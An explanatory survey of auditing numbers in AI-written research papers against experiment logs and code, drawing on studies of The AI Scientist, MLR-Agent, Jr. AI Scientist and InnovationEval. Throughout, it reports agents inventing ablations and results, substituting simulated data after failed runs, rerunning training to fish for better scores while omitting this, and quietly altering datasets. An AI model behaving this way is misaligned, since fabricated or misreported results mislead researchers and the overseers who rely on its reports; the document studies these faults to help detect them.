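# Checking the numbers in AI-written research papers against the experiment logs

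## How numbers get from an experiment into an AI-written paper

An AI scientist system is software built on language models that plans experiments, runs them and writes the paper reporting them. Most such systems work in machine learning, where an experiment is itself a program. Each run, meaning one execution of the experiment code with a given configuration, produces a log, which is the text the program prints as it goes (scores after each round of training, for example). Usually it also produces result files, which hold the measured values in a machine-readable format such as JSON or CSV. A reader who doubts a number in the paper can in principle look it up in these records. Checking papers against their logs means having a program or a language model do that lookup for every reported number.

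Some numbers in AI-written papers don't match the experiment logs, even when the same system ran the experiment and wrote the paper. Tracing a number from the experiment to the paper helps show how this can happen.

### From idea to manuscript

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) described the first system to cover every step from experiment to paper. The Tokyo company Sakana AI developed it with university researchers. The system starts from a template, a small working experiment written by people. A language model proposes an idea and a plan, and a search of the literature database Semantic Scholar removes ideas too close to published work. Aider, a coding assistant that also uses a language model, then edits the experiment script. A fixed command runs the script and saves each run's output in its own numbered folder. If the script crashes, Aider receives the error and tries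 again, up to four times. Each idea gets at most five rounds of experiments.

After each run, Aider receives the results as text and writes notes on them, as in a lab journal. It then edits a plotting script, adds a description of every plot to the notes, and fills in a blank conference paper section by section, using the notes and plots. The script generates the plots, but the language model types the numbers in the tables and sentences itself, and it rounds them and does arithmetic with them as it writes.

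A model can retype numbers from the logs correctly. Lu and colleagues compared the main table of one generated paper with the logs and found that every value matched, though the model had shortened the long decimals to three places. The paper also correctly reported a 12.8% reduction in an error measure, from 0.989 to 0.862. But for another dataset it reported a "3.3% improvement (from 0.090 to 0.093)", although lower is better on this measure, so the result had become worse. One table in one showcased paper is weak evidence of how often retyping succeeds, and Lu and colleagues list difficulty comparing the size of two numbers among the system's known failures.

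The successor system, described in *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), does more of the work by program. It drops the human-written template and replaces the single sequence of experiments with a tree. Each node records one attempt, including its plan, script, runtime, metrics, plotting script, plots, language models' comments on the results, and the error trace if the script crashed. The four experimental stages have node limits that total 57, and a language model picks the best node from each stage as the starting point for the next. The system repeats runs with different random seeds to calculate means and standard deviations.

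The experiment scripts save their measurements as numerical arrays, and the instructions for the final plots require a script that loads those arrays from their exact file paths. The rules are looser for single numbers, which the plotting model may copy from JSON summaries of the experiments. The model that writes the paper receives the same summaries as text and is told not to "hallucinate" any results that are missing from the logs. That instruction is the only safeguard for numbers in the tables and prose. The model also has many plausible numbers to choose from, because a paper has dozens of nodes behind it, many of them near-copies of one another.

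*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the journal account of both versions, describes the same hand-off, with journal-style notes feeding the write-up. More recent agents often work without a fixed pipeline. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied a benchmark called *Into the Unknown*, in which nine agents each received a published paper, a task description and a computing environment, and had to return a follow-up paper with their whole working directory. Each agent chose how to put numbers into its paper. Many computed values went in through macros, short names that the typesetting program replaces with a stored value, so those numbers did not have to be retyped.

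The artifacts, everything a system leaves behind besides the paper, line up with the steps roughly as follows.

| Step | What it leaves | How numbers move |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Research plan | No measured values yet |
| Code | Experiment scripts, configuration files | The model types settings into the code |
| Runs | Logs, error traces, result files | The program records them |
| Summaries | Notes or JSON summaries | A language model writes the notes and decides what to mention |
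| Plots | Plotting scripts, image files | A script loads them, apart from some single values |
| Write-up | Typesetting source, finished PDF | A language model types them, or macros insert them |

Some systems also keep the trajectory, the full record of the agent's messages, commands and tool outputs. It can show where a number came from when no file does.

### Four faults, and what a log can reveal

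In an invented example, an AI system trains an image classifier with a new way of distorting the training pictures, and its paper reports a test accuracy of 91.4%. Such a paper can go wrong in four distinct ways.

An AI-written paper may contain a number that no run produced. For example, its results table might list the classifier without the distortions at 88.2% even though nobody trained that classifier. Lu and colleagues report a similar problem with the first AI Scientist. An early prompt told the model to always include ablation studies, which are experiments that remove one component to measure its effect. When the system had not run any, it sometimes made up the entire table. Lu and colleagues changed the prompt to allow only results the system had directly observed.

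Comparing the paper with the logs can catch an invented number, because the number is missing from them. But a missing number isn't necessarily invented. The model may have calculated an average while writing and never saved it, or taken the figure from an earlier publication. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore label such values "not found" rather than fabricated. An invented number may also match a logged value by chance, especially if it is short, like 88.2, and the directory holds thousands of recorded values.

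A wrong-source number is harder to spot. For example, a paper might report a test accuracy of 91.4% when that was the accuracy on the validation set (the data used for tuning) and the test accuracy was 89.7%. The 91.4% might also be the baseline's accuracy, or the best of three seeds when the paper is supposed to report the average. A program that only searches the result files for 91.4 will find it without detecting the error. To catch the error, the auditor (the program or model doing the checking) has to establish what the recorded value measured and compare that with the sentence or table cell in the paper.

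A reported number can also be a placeholder that no experiment produced. For example, a script sets the accuracy to 0.914 where it should run an evaluation, then writes that value to the result file. The paper reports 91.4%, which matches the value stored under the right name for the right run, so the comparison passes. Rerunning the code gives 0.914 again, so only someone who reads the script will notice the problem. *FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, describes a real case from a conference for AI-authored papers, in which the evaluation script added random noise to a fixed base success rate of 0.85. The resulting paper reported 85.5 ± 4.5%, with a believable error bar that came from the added noise.

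Last, the number can be a correct measurement of the wrong thing. The classifier did score 91.4%, but the script never calls the distortion function, so the run measured an ordinary classifier. The log matches the paper in this case too. The first AI-written paper to pass peer review at a machine-learning workshop, where reviewers gave it 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, had problems of this kind. When Yamada and colleagues checked its code, they found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets. They also found that the paper's description could lead readers to think a penalty applied to one part of the network when the code applied it to another.

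Undisclosed changes to the data cause a similar problem. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, tested two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2. Both tended to generate synthetic datasets that the papers never mentioned, or to use only part of the data supplied. An accuracy measured on such data can match its log exactly, so comparing the two numbers would not reveal the change.

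Logs can reveal some mismatches between a paper's description and its code, because runs often print some of their own settings. In one benchmark submission that Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite, the paper claimed 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320. An auditor still has to read the code to check the parts of a method that the logs don't record and to catch placeholder results.

### Older checks that need only the paper

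Automated checks of reported numbers predate language models. Psychologists built two well-known tools that check human-written papers using only the text.

The tool statcheck recomputes p-values from other numbers that psychology papers normally print beside them. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. If a paper reports a t statistic of 2.20 with 28 degrees of freedom, the two-sided p-value has to be about 0.036, so if the paper prints 0.01, at least one of the three numbers is wrong. When statcheck was run on roughly 250,000 p-values, it found at least one inconsistency in about half the papers they came from, according to Alfaqeeh and colleagues.

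GRIM tests whether a reported mean is possible at all for the stated sample size. Suppose 28 people answer a question on a scale of whole numbers from 1 to 7, and the paper gives a mean of 3.47. The 28 answers must add up to a whole number. Multiplying back gives 3.47 × 28 = 97.16, so the nearest candidate totals are 97 and 98. But

97 / 28 = 3.464…, which rounds to 3.46, and

98 / 28 = 3.50.

No set of 28 whole-number answers has a mean of 3.47. Checking whether a reported mean is possible catches fewer errors as samples grow, because the possible means for N people are 1/N apart. With 100 or more people, every two-decimal mean is possible.

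The arithmetic also applies to machine learning, because accuracy is a mean of zeros and ones. An accuracy of 91.4% is impossible on a test set of 60 items, where 54 correct answers give 90.0% and 55 give 91.7%. With 10,000 items, any accuracy with one or two decimals is possible.

Statcheck and GRIM check whether a paper's numbers are consistent with each other, because in ordinary publishing nobody outside the laboratory has the output of the runs. They can miss a made-up accuracy of 88.2%, or a validation score in a column headed "test", because both are possible values. Results from Chen and colleagues give some indication of how many more errors can be found with the logs. Among 206 claims in AI-generated papers whose reported value was wrong by their criteria, 2.9% were mathematically impossible, while 85.9% conflicted with stored logs or other artifacts. The internal checks take little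 effort and are still worth running, but they are a small part of the checking when the logs are available.

### What different studies call fabrication

Headlines about AI-written papers tend to quote a fabrication rate, but "fabrication" can mean very different things. Chen and colleagues use it for any discrepancy between the method described in the paper and what the code implements, or between the reported results and those the code produces. A wrongly coded formula counts, even if nobody meant to deceive and nothing was made up. All four faults in the classifier example are fabrications by this definition.

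Alfaqeeh and colleagues call a reported number fabricated only if it was never produced. Under this definition, the validation accuracy presented as test accuracy is a misattribution. They think misattribution calls for a different remedy, since the number exists but the report has attached it to the wrong experiment. They found that most unsupported numbers in their sample were misattributed. The placeholder result is harder to classify. No measurement produced the 0.914, so it is fabricated in spirit, but it has a source in the files, and a procedure that looks only for a source would accept it.

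The share of claims counted as fabricated depends heavily on the definition. Under the broad definition, Chen and colleagues classed 21.2% of 6,978 claims as fabricated. Claims they attributed to a mismatch in the reported result itself, rather than in the data or the experimental procedure, made up 3.0%. Neither figure measures how many numbers had no source at all. Two studies of papers of similar quality can report rates that differ several times over, so a rate means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

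### Precision and recall

A similar mistake is easy to make when measuring how good an auditor is, because precision and recall both depend on what counts as positive. Precision is the share of the auditor's positive verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of all the true cases that it finds.

Suppose a paper has 100 numerical claims, and 80 of them are traceable, meaning that the records contain the value for the same experiment, metric and model that the paper names. An auditor certifies 50 claims as traceable, 45 of them correctly. With "traceable" as the positive class, precision is 45/50, or 90%, and recall is 45/80, or about 56%.

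The auditor did not certify 50 claims, and only 15 of them are untraceable. If we treat each of the 50 as an accusation, with "untraceable" as the positive class, the same verdicts have a precision of 15/50, or 30%, and a recall of 15/20, or 75%. The auditor is decent at certifying claims but would be very unreliable for making accusations.

Published studies differ on which verdict they count as positive, and precision measures how often that verdict is correct. Alfaqeeh and colleagues use "traceable" as the positive verdict, while Chen and colleagues use "fabricated". Chen's human experts checked only the claims the tool had flagged, because finding every fabrication in a paper by hand would take too much work. Their checks therefore give the tool's precision but not its recall, which is the share of all fabrications it caught.

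## Case reports: papers compared with their own runs

The first evidence about bad numbers in AI-written papers came from people who compared a few of these papers with the code and results behind them. Such comparisons can establish that a fault occurs, and the records often show how it happened. They are poor evidence of how common the fault is now, because the samples range from two to twenty papers, none was drawn at random from AI systems' output, and newer models have since replaced most of the ones tested.

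### Wrong numbers in finished manuscripts

In 2024, Lu and colleagues reported the earliest cases, in which an early version of their own system invented ablation tables. They changed their prompt as a result. Their account is anecdotal and is mainly of interest for the cause, which was that the paper had a place for results the experiments had not produced. The same thing happened later in systems built quite differently.

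An outside test followed in February 2025. For *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the released system with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. They wrote a template for it from their own field, recommender systems, which predict what a user will like. The template trained a simple algorithm on MovieLens-100k, a small standard set of film ratings, with the research goal of using less energy. Baumgart, then a third-year computer science student, set up the system and ran the experiments.

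The system worked on twelve ideas, ten of its own and two from the researchers. Five never ran because the system couldn't fix its own coding errors. The other seven each became a manuscript of six to eight pages that cost about $6 to produce. In four of the seven, Beel and colleagues found incorrect or hallucinated numerical results, including discrepancies in performance scores and hyperparameters (the settings of a training run). Four manuscripts also had structural faults, such as missing figures, repeated figures, or the leftover text "Conclusions Here" in place of a conclusion.

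Leftover text does little harm, since any reader will spot it, but it suggests how little the system checked its own output. The AI Scientist's automated reviewer recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts. It often criticized, fairly, the use of a single small dataset, but it overlooked the missing sections and the flawed results. It worked from the text of the PDF and couldn't interpret the tables or compare them with a result file.

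Finding wrong numbers in four of seven papers is a weak basis for estimating a rate. If the seven were a random sample of the system's papers, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share with wrong numbers would run from about 18% to 90%. They weren't a random sample, because they all came from one template, one dataset and one topic, as Beel and colleagues acknowledge. A manuscript with one mistyped setting also counts the same as one with an invented table, and "incorrect or hallucinated" covers both numbers taken from the wrong source and numbers with no source. The test does show that wrong numbers still reached finished papers after the developers had changed their prompt.

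### From a crashed experiment to placeholder data

In Beel's test, the AI Scientist produced no paper on an idea if its code kept crashing. Newer coding agents write their own scripts from scratch and decide when they are done, so they don't have to drop the idea in that situation.

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) collects 201 research tasks from workshops at three large machine-learning conferences. It also introduces MLR-Agent, a simple AI scientist system that handles a task in four steps: idea, proposal, experiments and paper. Various language models can do the thinking and writing, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, always runs the experiments, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then score the work, and for the experiments they also examine the execution log.

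The benchmark is best known for the statement in its abstract that coding agents produce fabricated or invalidated results in, for example, 80% of cases. That figure comes from ten tasks given to one agent running one model, not from all 201 tasks or all six language models in the study. Chen, Xiong and colleagues picked the ten by hand to keep the experiments manageable. All were from 2025 workshops, and most were about trustworthy AI. The judge models classified the reported results in eight of the ten as coming from synthesized or placeholder data rather than from running the experiment. The 95% interval for eight out of ten is about 44% to 97%, so 80% is a loose estimate even for this agent on similar tasks.

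Chen, Xiong and colleagues read the agent's execution traces and found that its use of simulated results often began with an ordinary failure, such as a runtime error or a software dependency it couldn't resolve. The agent wrote code to generate simulated results instead of stopping to report the failure, and these went into the results folder in place of measurements. The next model in the pipeline wrote the paper from a summary of those results.

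In such a chain, the writing model can copy every number and the paper will match the result file, as with the hard-coded 0.914 in the classifier example. People can still catch the problem. A human reviewer distrusted one of the benchmark's papers because its R² scores, which measure how much of the variation in the data a model explains, were unrealistic. The judge found the invalid results by inspecting the code, and the execution log then showed that the experiment had failed to run and the agent had simulated the results.

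The agent's prompt explicitly prohibited this with the line "Do not use synthetic results or generate any fake data". But the same prompt also required a script that runs without any errors, results for every baseline, figures that aren't empty, and tables comparing the new method with the baselines. It allowed the agent to use a smaller subset if a dataset was too large, but gave no alternative for an experiment that wouldn't run. Chen, Xiong and colleagues suspect that Claude Code prioritizes complete, error-free-looking output and has learned to get around obstacles by making up plausible results. The prompt's requirements would also push an agent to make up results, and the two explanations are hard to separate without testing a more lenient prompt.

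The eight-in-ten count is only as reliable as the judge models that produced it. Ten experts who had reviewed for major conferences also scored the generated papers, two to a paper. The judges' scores differed from the experts' by about as much as the experts' differed from each other. That is somewhat reassuring about the judges' ratings on a ten-point scale, but it doesn't test whether a verdict of "placeholder data" is right.

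The judges also disagreed a lot with each other. For MLR-Agent papers written with o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, Gemini gave an average soundness score of 2.0 and Claude gave 5.6. For papers by The AI Scientist-v2 on the same tasks, Gemini gave the higher score, 5.0 to Claude's 2.4. Averaging both judges' scores gives 3.8 for MLR-Agent and 3.7 for The AI Scientist-v2, which doesn't show the disagreement.

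A second check in the same study is better evidence, because people checked the verdicts. Chen, Xiong and colleagues took one paper per task from each of the two systems, twenty in all. The AI Scientist-v2 used o4-mini for everything, while MLR-Agent used o4-mini for the ideas and writing and Claude Code for the experiments. The judge models searched each paper for faked results, methods described but never implemented, incorrect citations and mathematical errors. Results counted as faked if they were fabricated or came from experiments that were never run. Human annotators then read the evidence for each reported fault and decided whether the fault was real.

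More than half of each system's ten papers contained faked results, including almost all of those from The AI Scientist-v2, even though that system's instructions also forbid hallucinated results. These counts may be too low, because the annotators worked from the judges' reports and could reject false alarms but were unlikely to notice a fake that both judges had missed. The counts also include any paper with at least one fake, so they don't measure what share of the numbers were faked. Chen, Zhao and colleagues later audited papers from both systems claim by claim.

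### Experiments that exist only in the text

A system can run all its main experiments properly and still describe others that it never ran. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025), from a team in Tokyo, gives the clearest account of this. The team's system starts from a published paper, with its source text and code, and tries to improve on the paper's method. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, writes the experiment code and later the manuscript, but it isn't permitted to run the experiments. A fixed program runs each script, which rules out one easy way of faking a run. The writing agent then receives structured summaries of the results. A program also turns the ablation results into finished tables, which greatly reduced copying errors.

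The system produced eighteen papers, six for each of three starting papers. An author who knew the starting paper well picked the best of each six, and the team checked those three manuscripts against the code and results. Miyai had been first author of two of the three starting papers, so the team knew the material unusually well. They found no citations of nonexistent papers and no invalid methods such as training on test data. But they found several descriptions of auxiliary experiments that had never been run, and they point to passages in two of the three papers, even though the writing agent was explicitly told not to include nonexistent results.

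The fabrications appeared in the ablations and analysis, not in the main results. Miyai and colleagues call this especially tricky because a fabrication in the main results is easy to notice, but even a human reviewer may miss one in a secondary analysis. Automated checks can miss them too. If a paper says only that performance stayed stable as some setting varied between 0.1 and 0.5, a program that looks up reported scores has nothing to search for. An auditor would have to look for runs with those settings and notice that there aren't any.

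The development history shows that the writing agent invented some of the ablations in response to automated reviews. Reviewers based on GPT-4o commented on each draft, and the agent then revised it. When a reviewer complained that the ablation studies were insufficient, the agent often made some up, and the review score rose. At that stage the agent could only edit text. The demand for ablations came from a reviewer here, rather than from the prompt as in Lu and colleagues' system.

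Miyai and colleagues tried two remedies. They instructed the agent, partly in capital letters, not to invent data when feedback called for a new experiment, and they gave it fuller summaries that described each experiment's settings and outcome in detail. They found the summaries particularly important, because an agent without enough real information tended to fabricate even when told not to. They based this judgment on their experience building the system. The remedies reduced the problem, but the final papers still contained invented experiments.

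Automated reviewing may favour the worse papers. DeepReviewer, a language model trained to review papers, gave a score of 6 to the manuscript the team selected for one starting paper. It gave 6.25 and 6.5 to two other manuscripts generated from the same starting paper, but when the team read those, it found more hallucinated numbers and claims. A reviewer that sees only the manuscript cannot tell a real ablation from a fake one, so both raise the score. Because the team selected which manuscripts to publish, the three published papers probably look better than the other fifteen would have.

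Agents sometimes respond to criticism by adding caveats rather than inventing something. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026) describes an experiment in which agents took on the research questions of two papers that were still unpublished, so that the answers wouldn't be online. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when incoming data no longer resembles the data that a model for tables was built on. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, a general agent framework, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. They had instructions to seek AI reviews of their drafts, and across dozens of rounds the agent's review of its own work never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats to their existing findings and carried on in the same direction.

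That made for weak papers, but adding a caveat is much more honest than inventing an ablation. The contrast doesn't establish that the newer model was responsible for the difference, because the two projects also differed in their instructions, their tools and what the agents could do after a bad review (the 2026 agents could still run experiments).

### Measured numbers that mislead

Checking a paper against its log won't catch some misleading numbers, because a run did produce them. One of Beel's manuscripts concerned cross-validation, in which a program splits the data into several parts and tests the model on each part in turn. The proposed method would save energy by choosing the number of parts, e, as the program ran, trying values from 2 to 5. The code left e at 2 throughout, and the system never reran the ordinary method for comparison. The new method appeared more accurate, which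 Beel and colleagues call impossible, since by design it can save energy but can't improve performance. Another manuscript presented an energy-saving algorithm whose training time fell from 116 to 115 seconds while its memory use rose. The manuscript didn't discuss whether the one-second difference was more than noise.

Miyai and colleagues ran into a subtler version while building their system. In one of their tasks, a model has to distinguish images of familiar classes from those of unfamiliar ones. The standard code processes the images in batches that each contain only one kind. The coding agent repeatedly came up with the idea of normalizing scores using each batch's own statistics. Those statistics reflected which kind of image the batch held, so the adjustment produced false gains. The team says an expert sees the mistake at once. Comparing the paper with the log wouldn't reveal it,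 because the log contains the same inflated score.

A researcher can also get an impressive number out of a useless method by running it many times and reporting the best run. Take an invented method that does nothing. Its score varies from run to run around an average of 60, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The expected best score depends on the number of runs:

| Runs | Expected best score |
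|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 |
| 5 | 61.2 |
| 10 | 61.5 |
| 20 | 61.9 |

If the baseline gets one run and the new method gets ten, the new method will on average seem 1.5 points better, even though every score is a real measurement.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results of InnovationEval, a test built by the research group Epoch AI. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, without internet access, to invent a better method of post-training, the stage that refines a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their methods with a technique from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of that technique's gain. The figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI allowed for slower training and counted only the part of the method within the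 rules. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, although its write-up claimed one.

Both models struggled to make progress and turned to rerunning nearly identical training runs, which let random variation raise their scores. According to the transcripts, both were aware that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 noted that it was rerunning "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, while Sol's omitted them. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, and they excluded the gains from the reruns.

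The sample is two write-ups on one task, but the models were recent and the checkers hadn't built them. To catch the fault, an auditor has to count the runs behind the reported score and compare that count with what the paper discloses, because the score itself does appear in the logs. This is possible only if the system keeps its discarded runs. Beel and colleagues had already recommended that AI-generated studies come with logs of abandoned runs, along with the prompts and intermediate code changes. The trajectory also includes the agent's stated reason for starting another run, which result files can't provide.

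The trajectory can also show where a method came from. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released while Epoch AI was finishing the project, scored highest on the task with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of the human technique. Astra never mentioned the technique, though it had searched the starting code for the technique's abbreviation. Owen and Bye believe that Astra had memorized the paper and that its score was mostly due to this.

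In the experiment with the two unpublished papers, the agents' conclusions were misleading. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission and rejected both attempts, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They complained, among other things, that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents proposed sensible hypotheses, dismissed them after tests on small hand-made or synthetic datasets, and then presented the negative results as substantial findings. Tests that small can easily miss a real effect, so a reported accuracy can match the log exactly and still be weak evidence that the idea doesn't work.

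The graders had their own answers to the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers, so they may have been harsh. The logs partly support their judgments. The team's summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, reports over a hundred hours of log analysis, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues list five recurring failures, and invented numbers are not among them. That is mildly encouraging, but people reading logs for poor research judgment might miss a wrong digit in a table.

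## A controlled test of auditing with and without the logs

In the case reports, whoever checked a paper already had its code and logs, so those cases can't show how much the records helped. Luo and colleagues measured this in an experiment first released in September 2025. They assembled research projects by two AI scientist systems. Half of the projects had a known fault, and a language model looked for the faults with either the paper alone or the paper, logs and code.

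The faults were errors of method: choosing easy tests, training on test data (data leakage), reporting whichever metric looks best, and using test scores to pick the result to report. The last directly affects the numbers in a paper. The undisclosed changes to datasets mentioned earlier were discovered during the leakage test.

### A task with a known best score

A published benchmark and its usual scores may be in a language model's training data, so Luo and colleagues made up their own task, Symbolic Pattern Reasoning. Each item is a sequence of coloured shapes, and the task is to decide whether the sequence obeys a hidden rule, such as having an even number of red squares. They gave the task to The AI Scientist-v2 and to Agent Laboratory, which works through a fixed series of stages from literature review to report.

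Both systems made questionable choices about what to report, though these didn't always make their results look better. When the instructions listed the best known score on each of 20 versions of the task, 47.1% of the versions The AI Scientist-v2 chose came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% when the scores weren't listed. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four versions on the list, whatever their difficulty. Luo and colleagues also offered two equally valid accuracy scores, one giving more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to sequences with many colours. Agent Laboratory's choice between them depended on their order in the instructions. When the shape score came first, the system reported only that score in all 20 runs, even when the colour score was higher.

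For the leakage test, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would still get the flipped items wrong and score about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that test labels had leaked into training.

Several scores were much higher for a different reason. In five of its twenty runs, The AI Scientist-v2 had cut down the supplied dataset or made a new one. Those runs reported 80.3%, 97.5% and, three times, 100%. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs, and neither paper disclosed it. One reported 71.0% on a subset, just above the 70% ceiling, and the other reported an unremarkable 66.0% on synthetic data. The substitution in the second run was recorded only in its logs, which gave faster training or prototyping as the reason. In *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a talk about the study, Kasirzadeh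 says these systems do peek at test data, but the paper reports no run that trained on it.

A reader who knew about the flipped labels could reject a score of 100% on sight. In ordinary research nobody knows the ceiling.

To test whether the systems selected experiments by test score, Luo and colleagues took five finished experiments from each of 20 projects. The five ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the order of the test scores, left everything else unchanged, and had each system's own selection step pick a winner. If that step didn't use test scores, its choices would have stayed the same.

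Both systems' choices changed a lot when the test scores were reversed. With the original scores, The AI Scientist-v2 picked the top experiment in 82.0% of 200 trials and never picked the bottom one. After the reversal, it picked the original top experiment in 31.5% of trials and the original bottom one, which now had the best test score, in 49.0%. Agent Laboratory picked the original top experiment less often after the reversal (43.5%, down from 78.5%) and the original bottom one more often (10.0%, up from 1.0%).

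Reversed scores are unusual. A method that does very well in training and badly on the test has often just memorized its training data, so a careful researcher might also hesitate to pick it. The experiment therefore shows that test scores influence which method is picked, but not how much they inflate the numbers in real papers.

The inflation is larger when the test set is smaller. Suppose five methods all have a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are independent. With 10,000 test items, the best of the five will score about 80.5% on average. With 200 items, it will score about 83.3%. A system that cuts down its test set and then picks the winner by test score therefore increases the inflation.

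### What the auditor saw and found

For each pitfall, Luo and colleagues built a set of 200 projects, half with the pitfall and half without, and labelled them by hand in advance. Some pitfalls were rare or absent in what the systems produced, so the team inserted them. To insert leakage, for example, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and edited the logs to match.

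The auditor was a May 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast, inexpensive Google model. Each prompt named one pitfall and included the task description, a checklist and the paper. In the second condition, it also included the logs and code. The auditor answered yes or no and explained why.

| Pitfall | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Faulty projects caught, with logs and code | Sound projects flagged, with logs and code |
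|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

Luo and colleagues also report F1, a single score that is high only when precision and recall are both high. With "faulty" as the positive verdict,

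F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The auditor's overall F1 was 0.48 with the paper alone and 0.75 with the logs and code. Flipping a coin would give an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of about 0.50, so the auditor was essentially guessing when it had only the paper. An auditor that called every project faulty would have 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 0.67, so the 0.75 is less impressive than it looks. Accuracy is the better guide here because that auditor would still score only 50%.

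*VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise from 55.0% to 82.0% for the same experiment, perhaps using figures from an earlier version. Luo and colleagues give a p-value below 10⁻⁷ for all four pitfalls. But with 200 projects in each set, the accuracies in the table imply p-values of about 0.002 for easy benchmarks and 0.001 for selection by test score, so those gains are still unlikely to be due to chance.

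The logs and code helped most with leakage and metric misuse, the two pitfalls that Luo and colleagues say they had to plant. The planting may partly explain this, because they describe changing the code and logs of these projects but not the papers. If the papers stayed the same, an auditor reading only the paper had no sign of the fault to find, so its score on leakage was bound to be near chance. For the other two pitfalls, accuracy rose by 15 and 16.5 points, which may be closer to the benefit for faults that arise naturally.

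The auditor always got the logs and code together, so the experiment doesn't show which helped more. Luo and colleagues suggest that code exposes leakage, because the script defines the data split, and that logs expose selective reporting, because they include the runs the paper leaves out. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The auditor still missed a third of the projects that selected by test score, even though it could see every run. The end of the published prompt for that pitfall is about data leakage instead, apparently because of a copying mistake. If the auditor received that wording, the mistake may have hurt its performance.

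### What 74% accuracy means for a reviewer

Half the projects in the experiment were faulty, but a conference doesn't know what share of its submissions are faulty. The table below takes the auditor's overall rates when it had the logs and code, and applies them to 1,000 papers for three assumed shares of faulty papers.

| Faulty papers in 1,000 | Faulty papers flagged | Sound papers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
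|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78 | 270 | 22% |
| 300 | 235 | 210 | 53% |
| 500 | 392 | 150 | 72% |

If one paper in ten is faulty, almost four out of five flags are false alarms, so an editor couldn't reject papers on that basis. The auditor could still help decide which papers people should read closely, because only about 3% of the papers it didn't flag would be faulty. If the auditor saw only the paper, it would flag 446 of the 1,000 papers, and 47 of those would be faulty, which is hardly better than picking at random.

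These rates are for one question at a time. A reviewer would want to ask about all four pitfalls, and each question can raise a false alarm. If the errors are independent, about 77% of papers with none of the four pitfalls would be flagged at least once.

But the false-alarm rate can change with the wording of the task. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had a language model check scientific code, then reworded the task to make clear which part of the problem the code was meant to solve. After the rewording, the model flagged 36.0% of correct code, down from 68.7%, and caught 72.8% of defective code, down from 87.7%. Better instructions might also reduce false alarms in Luo's test, though perhaps with a similar drop in the share of real problems caught.

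### Requiring logs from authors

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require every AI-generated paper to include the trace logs and code from the whole automated process. Their experiment supports this, since their auditor was useless without those records. The audit by Chen, Zhao and colleagues also supports it, since AI reviewers that read only the text missed 86.2% of the fabricated claims.

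Requiring files doesn't guarantee that they contain results. At Agents4Science, a conference for AI-authored papers, the *Code Audit Report* on one submission usefully pointed out that the submitted folder held no experimental outputs, only a link to an anonymous website. But the same report also complained that the code called models that "do not exist in OpenAI's public API", including GPT-5 and o3, which are both real OpenAI models.

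Authors could also edit their logs before submitting them, as Luo and colleagues did to plant faults. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) calls for tamper-evident records, produced during the run by a process the author doesn't control. It shows readers two plausible tables of results and asks which is real, then reveals that both are made up. A tamper-evident record would expose numbers that no program produced, but not a placeholder result that a script had printed.

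### Planted faults in reported numbers

Luo's auditor gave one verdict per project, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that other studies of research agents also judge whole submissions. An auditor could judge whole projects well and still miss one wrong cell in a results table. Several studies from 2026 test more specific mismatches.

*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 real mismatches between papers and their code from GitHub issues and reproducibility studies, and had GPT-5 plant another 543. It gave 22 models each paper and its code and asked them to list the discrepancies. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real mismatches. GPT-5 found 70.0% of the planted ones, though it had written them itself. The models did worst when the paper left out something important that the code did, the kind of mismatch an undisclosed subset creates.

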